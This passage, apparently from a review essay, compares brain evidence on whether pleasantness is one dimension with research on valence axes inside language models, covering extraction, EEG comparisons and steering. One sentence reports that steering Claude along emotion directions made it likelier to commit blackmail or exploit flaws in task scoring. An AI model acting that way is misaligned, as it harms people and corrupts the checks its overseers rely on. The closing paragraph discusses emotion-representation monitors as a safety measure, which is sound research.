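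Neither theory requires a single dimension running from bad to good. The contents "good" and "bad" could correspond to the two ends of one neural axis or to two separate magnitudes, and so could the contents "more" and "less".

### Findings that would count for each side

Most of these disagreements have consequences that experiments could check. The table gives the result that would favour each side.

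| Test | Favours one kind | Favours several kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Train a decoder on the pleasantness of tastes, then test it on music, jokes and company | It works almost as well | It works only for tastes and similar bodily pleasures |
| Stimulate or suppress a site that changes how pleasant food is | Other pleasures change in proportion | Only food changes |
| Have people match pleasures of different kinds in strength | Matches are stable and agree with one another | Matches shift or contradict one another |
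| Compare guilt with nausea of equal unpleasantness | A shared pattern tracks both, whatever people are thinking about | Each has its own pattern, and no shared pattern tracks unpleasantness |

A positive decoder result would need support from the other tests, because decoders can pick up salience or preparation to give a rating instead of valence. Intervening on a brain site is more demanding because it tests whether the same mechanism makes different things pleasant.

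Two narrower claims could also be tested. If pleasantness and unpleasantness are separate magnitudes, as Carruthers proposes, some interventions should weaken all unpleasant feelings, from nausea to grief, without changing pleasures. If every intervention that changed one also changed the other, his reason for separating them would be much weaker. The proposal that valence and value are different kinds predicts that a signal common to all the senses will follow what people would choose, even when that conflicts with how they feel. When a sick person swallows a foul but effective medicine, the general signal should be positive and only the signals for taste and smell negative. If the general signal were negative too, it would be tracking how the medicine tastes, and the common code would be valence.

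## What the brain evidence implies for a single valence axis in AI models

Several teams have found a valence axis inside large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. This axis is a direction in a model's internal activity that runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, and it agrees fairly well with people's ratings. It describes how the model represents text about emotions, not whether the model feels anything. Interpreting the axis raises many of the same problems as interpreting a brain scan, but researchers can read every number inside an open model exactly, whereas the voxels in a brain scan blur neighbouring signals together.

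### Two ways to find an axis

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the list has 4,608 numbers, so an activation is a point in a 4,608-dimensional space. A valence axis is one direction in that space.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found the best-known axis, in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their procedure and repeats it on Gemma:

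1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions.
2. The researchers averaged the activations within each story, starting from the 50th token, and then averaged over all the stories about the same emotion.
3. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. The result shows what sets that emotion apart.
4. They removed the directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most.
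5. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the 171 emotions differed most.

These steps use no human ratings. Even so, across the 45 emotions with available ratings, an emotion's position along Claude's leading direction correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated it. The direction accounted for about 27% of the variation between emotions.

The other method fits a direction to ratings. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations for text samples expressing each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral text. They then had the model rate the 27 emotion words for pleasantness, and fitted a direction that predicted these ratings from these differences. When they used human ratings instead, they got nearly the same direction.

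Both methods return one direction whether or not the model represents valence on one line. In the first section's example, the code with separate axes for good and bad would also produce a leading direction that correlates perfectly with pleasantness and accounts for 91% of the variation. A strong valence axis is therefore no evidence against separate codes for pleasant and unpleasant.

### An axis that moves

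The axis is not unique to Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two smaller open models, using nine stories per emotion.

| Source | Model | Correlation with rated pleasantness | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | about two thirds of the way through |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | two thirds of the way through |
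| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | best layer |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | best layer |

The differences between these figures mean little. Hollowell's 95% confidence interval, 0.54 to 0.85, includes the result for Claude. The figures for the two smaller models come from a different set of ratings, and picking the best of 30 or 40 layers tends to raise a correlation. Hollowell's result is the most informative because Gemma 2 27B had no training as a chatbot, so the axis doesn't depend on that training.

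The correlation between a model's leading direction and valence depends heavily on the layer. In Apertus-8B, the two were almost unrelated through the first half of the layers, and then the correlation rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with one set of stories, the correlation instead peaked early and fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42.

Valence is probably still present at that layer, since the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar throughout Gemma-4-E4B. The first principal component is the direction along which the emotions differ most. If another difference between emotions becomes slightly larger than valence, the first component will track that difference instead, but valence may still be readable along another direction.

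van der Ben and colleagues also compared the axes from different layers directly, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular. When they ran Apertus-8B on its own stories, no two layers had axes with a cosine above 0.49. They conclude that valence is recoverable in both models but not along a consistent axis.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise, given how few stories they used. Hollowell used far more and found that the correlation with ratings held steady over the later-middle layers. But each layer could have its own axis that predicts ratings equally well, so this result doesn't show that the direction stays the same across layers.

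The valence axis also depends on the texts used to find it. Stories written by Gemma gave cleaner valence directions in both models than stories written by Apertus. But *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found similar valence directions in English, Polish and French text, with English and Polish the closest. The method matters too. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), an axis built from nine emotion averages was almost perpendicular to directions built from contrasting pairs (average cosine 0.04). In a space with thousands of dimensions, several quite different directions can predict the same ratings, so any one valence axis may be one of many.

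### Predicting ratings of words

Sun and colleagues tested their axis on 44,728 English words that people had rated for pleasantness. In Llama 3.1-8B, a word's position on the axis correlated with its rating at 0.71 in the best layer, so the axis accounts for about half the variation in ratings. This is a much harder test than the original fit, which reached 0.97 but used only 27 emotions. The correlation for the arousal axis was only 0.23, perhaps because how exciting a word is depends more on context.

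In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result without relying on a single axis. They broke the activations of a Gemma model and a Llama model into thousands of simpler features and used these to predict ratings of English and Chinese words. When they compressed the features into three dimensions, all three correlated with both valence and arousal, so none represented valence alone.

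### A model axis and the human brain

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, make a bolder claim, that the same valence direction exists in language models and in human brain activity. Their brain data come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote nine short stories, one neutral and eight about different emotions, and had a model produce 50 paraphrases of each. The joy story is about an unexpected acceptance letter.
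2. They averaged the activations of the model Qwen3-4B for each story, and took the leading direction of the nine averages as the axis.
3. They used existing EEG recordings of 123 people watching 28 emotional video clips. Averaging over people and time left 160 measurements per clip, from 32 electrodes and five frequency bands.
4. They gave the model a written description of each clip and calculated its position on the axis.
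5. They fitted a regression that predicted this position from the 160 measurements, and tested it each time on a clip left out of the fitting.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's axis, 0.87 with an axis from CLIP (a model that links pictures and text), and 0.07 with a random direction.

People's ratings can explain nearly all of this agreement. The same kind of regression predicted people's pleasantness ratings of the clips with a correlation of 0.86, and the Qwen axis correlated with those ratings at 0.94. If the ratings were the only link between the EEG and the model, we would expect a correlation of about 0.86 × 0.94 = 0.81, and the actual figure was 0.80. The model's axis therefore seems to work as a substitute for people's ratings, and gives no further evidence that the model resembles the brain.

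A random direction is also a weak control, because it doesn't represent any meaningful property of the clips. A stronger control would be an axis for another meaningful property, such as how much movement the clips contain. The team did test an arousal axis, which related to the EEG more weakly (between 0.18 and 0.41).

Leaving out one clip at a time is also a lenient test. Each emotion had three or four clips, so when an anger clip was left out, the regression could predict it from what the other anger clips had in common. Leaving out all the clips for an emotion at once would test whether the regression had learned anything that applies across emotions.

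In follow-up tests, Radwan and colleagues found that the correlation at the single strongest combination of electrode and frequency was 0.48 across all 28 clips, 0.87 among the nine meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness, and −0.02 among the other 19. Those 19 included joy, fear, disgust and sadness, which a general valence signal should separate easily. This breakdown covers only one of the 160 measurements, so the full regression may do better, but the team describes the effect as a contrast between anger and warm positive emotions.

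The signal was strongest at the back of the head, over the visual areas, and the team attributes it to the visual content of the clips. It was also not consistent within individuals. At the eight electrodes that worked best for the group, the average correlation within a person was −0.06. Choosing the best measurement separately for each person raised the average strength of the correlation to 0.62, but with 28 clips, the largest of 160 unrelated correlations would typically reach about 0.5 by chance.

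A second dataset, with 16 people and different clips, gives some support. The best single measurement there correlated with the axis at 0.62, more than random directions did, and the signal was again weakest at the front of the head. Something in EEG probably does vary with the pleasantness of video clips, but it could still be a response to how the clips look.

The team's other main argument is that 36 networks trained to name emotions from EEG "rediscovered" the axis. The more accurate a network was, the more closely its leading direction followed the model's axis (r = 0.885). But 6.5% of random directions gave a correlation at least as high. The networks had also learned from emotion labels, so we would expect them to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions even if humans and machines did not share a code.

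Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same EEG recordings to compare the overall arrangement of emotions in brains and language models. They trained classifiers to tell each pair of emotions apart, treated the accuracy as a distance, and drew a map from the distances. In three language models, the map was V-shaped, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. The EEG map also looked like a V. They compared the maps by eye, on one dataset, and caution that the resemblance isn't evidence of shared cognitive encoding.

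### Three meanings of "match"

When researchers say that a model's axis matches human valence, they can mean three quite different things:

| Kind of match | What it requires | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The axis predicts how pleasant people rate words, emotions or clips | Tested in many models, with correlations mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Geometry | Experiences that evoke similar brain activity have similar activations in the model | A comparison of EEG and model maps by eye; the EEG regression tested only one dimension |
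| Role | The axis does in the model what valence does in people, such as guiding choices and learning | Experiments that changed activations along the axis, without a direct comparison with people |

If a model's valence axis matches people only in their ratings, training on human writing could easily explain the match. To predict the next word, a model has to learn that "delightful" and "dreadful" appear in different contexts, and people's ratings of words draw on the same patterns of use. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with rated pleasantness in Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for tokens when they enter the model. Much of the valence axis therefore exists before any layer has processed a story.

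Someone born without a sense of smell could learn from books to rank many smells much as other people do, with roses above rotten eggs. Their brain would not need to share the geometry of the patterns that smells evoke in other people, and the ranking would not need to play the same role in their behavior, such as making them hold their breath near a rubbish bin.

The best evidence about what the axis does in a model comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations while it writes. Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence axis as it answered 130 neutral prompts. Steering one way raised the rated pleasantness of its text by 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. The axis therefore influences what the model writes, rather than only correlating with ratings.

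Changing the tone of a text is far from what valence does in people. Sofroniew and colleagues' results come closer. As van der Ben and colleagues describe them, steering Claude along emotion directions changed its preferences and made it more likely to commit blackmail or exploit flaws in how a task was scored. But even a change in decisions can have a simple cause. Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama along the arousal axis strongly affected how often it refused requests. Their explanation is that typical refusal words, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the emotional space from words of agreement, so steering makes them more or less likely. This is very different from how a bad mood makes a person uncooperative.

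Hollowell also describes an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), who derived an axis from reinforcement learning. This axis aligned closely with the valence axis from emotion stories (R² = 0.948), and part of it was already present before such training. Because the result links the valence axis to learning, it is the strongest hint that the axis plays a role like that of valence in brains. But in the rat experiments, "wanting" could change without "liking". An axis that follows reward in a model might correspond to either, and comparing it with emotion words can't show which.

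### Which brain tests researchers have run on models

Brain researchers learned not to accept that a signal represents valence until it had passed tests designed to disprove it. Few of those tests have a counterpart in research on valence in AI models.

Researchers have come closest to running the test of transfer between types of input. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports valence axes in models of text, images, sound and EEG, and Radwan and colleagues built an axis from nine pictures that predicted people's ratings of other pictures at 0.87. But in both cases the researchers fitted a separate axis for each type of input. The ventral temporal cortex would pass such a test even though it represents the valence of pictures and of tastes in unrelated patterns. True cross-decoding would mean fitting an axis to stories and applying it unchanged to pictures, in a model that accepts both.

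A valence axis can transfer between kinds of text. Radwan and colleagues extracted one from nine stories, and without further training it scored a positive film review above a negative one 83% of the time. Transfer between languages depended on the model. When they translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and extracted the axis from Qwen3-4B again, it performed at chance on English reviews, but an axis from a model built for many languages succeeded.

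None of these studies reports training on one sign of valence and testing on the other, which is the test that gave evidence against a single axis for smells. Researchers could easily run it by fitting a direction to the ratings of pleasant words alone and checking whether it ranks "annoying" above "agonising". Steering can't replace this test, because if a model had separate axes for good and bad, steering it along the fitted direction would raise one and lower the other, and the tone of its text would change just as it did in Llama.

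Choi and Weber's V-shaped maps suggest that salience would affect the result. The narrower the V, the stronger salience is relative to valence, and strong salience can reverse the ranking even when a valence line exists. The maps can't show how narrow the V is, because accuracy is a poor measure of distance once classifiers can separate almost every pair.

Other studies have tested whether models process pleasant and unpleasant text at different stages. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) examined three small models and located negative valence in early layers and positive valence in middle to late ones. But *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that positive emotion words often became readable first in Gemma models. We would expect neither order if a model computed one number and then read off its sign. However, separate early steps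 could still feed into a single axis later.

Brain experiments on burns, pressure, noises and pictures found both a common code for unpleasantness and codes for particular kinds. Models clearly represent different kinds of emotion differently. In Hollowell's analysis, the valence axis accounts for only 27% of the variation between emotions, and fear, anger and guilt form distinct groups. But the analysis has only one average for each emotion, so it can't show whether the axis tracks the severity of a fear, a pain and a humiliation equally well. A closer counterpart to the brain experiments would use stories about several kinds of bad experience, each at four levels of severity, and compare one common direction with a separate direction for each kind.

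Researchers have partly tested whether a valence axis in AI models is separate from salience. The axis can't be pure salience, but it may still carry some. Arousal rose by 0.49 points when Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards pleasant text, and by 0.22 when they steered it towards unpleasant text. They point out that strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language both tend to be exciting, so the rise may come from language itself. Arousal is also not quite the same as salience. The word ratings contain everything needed to test the separation directly by entering valence and salience in the same regression, as the smell experiment did.

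### Whether a single axis is the right thing to expect

If human valence is not a single dimension, a model that closely resembled the brain should not have a single valence axis either. It should have partly separate directions for good and bad, and further directions for different kinds of unpleasantness. On this view, a model with a single axis from bad to good would match people's ratings because it had lost the structure behind them. Rating scales can make valence look one-dimensional because people have to rate a toothache and a tragedy on the same scale.

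Radwan and colleagues provide some evidence that even in models, a single axis does not hold all the information about valence. They removed their axis from Qwen3-4B's activations and trained a new classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. Almost everything the model represents about whether a review is favourable was therefore available outside that axis.

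There are also good reasons to expect a single axis. Language models learn from text, and people describe meals, marriages and holidays with the same words, such as "wonderful" and "awful", mostly regardless of which senses were involved. Valence may therefore be more one-dimensional in text than in brains. Reinforcement learning also favors a single axis, because it usually scores each outcome with one number. Even in people, many separate evaluations may combine into one overall feeling, and a model could learn that feeling from text without learning the evaluations behind it.

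It is reasonable to expect a single axis in a model to predict valence ratings, because each rating is itself a single number. The brain evidence makes it more likely that a model's representations contain a shared valence direction alongside several specific ones. It gives little guidance about what role a shared direction would play in a model, because the signals for pleasure, pursuit and learning can vary independently in animals, and nobody has tried to separate them in a model.

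Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that monitoring emotion representations could give early warning of trouble inside a model. A monitor that tracked only one axis could miss some kinds of trouble, just as the brain signature for unpleasant pictures largely missed painful heat. It could also fail if researchers took the axis from the wrong layer or an unsuitable set of stories. Monitoring several directions would be safer, provided researchers had tested each one on kinds of text not used to find it.
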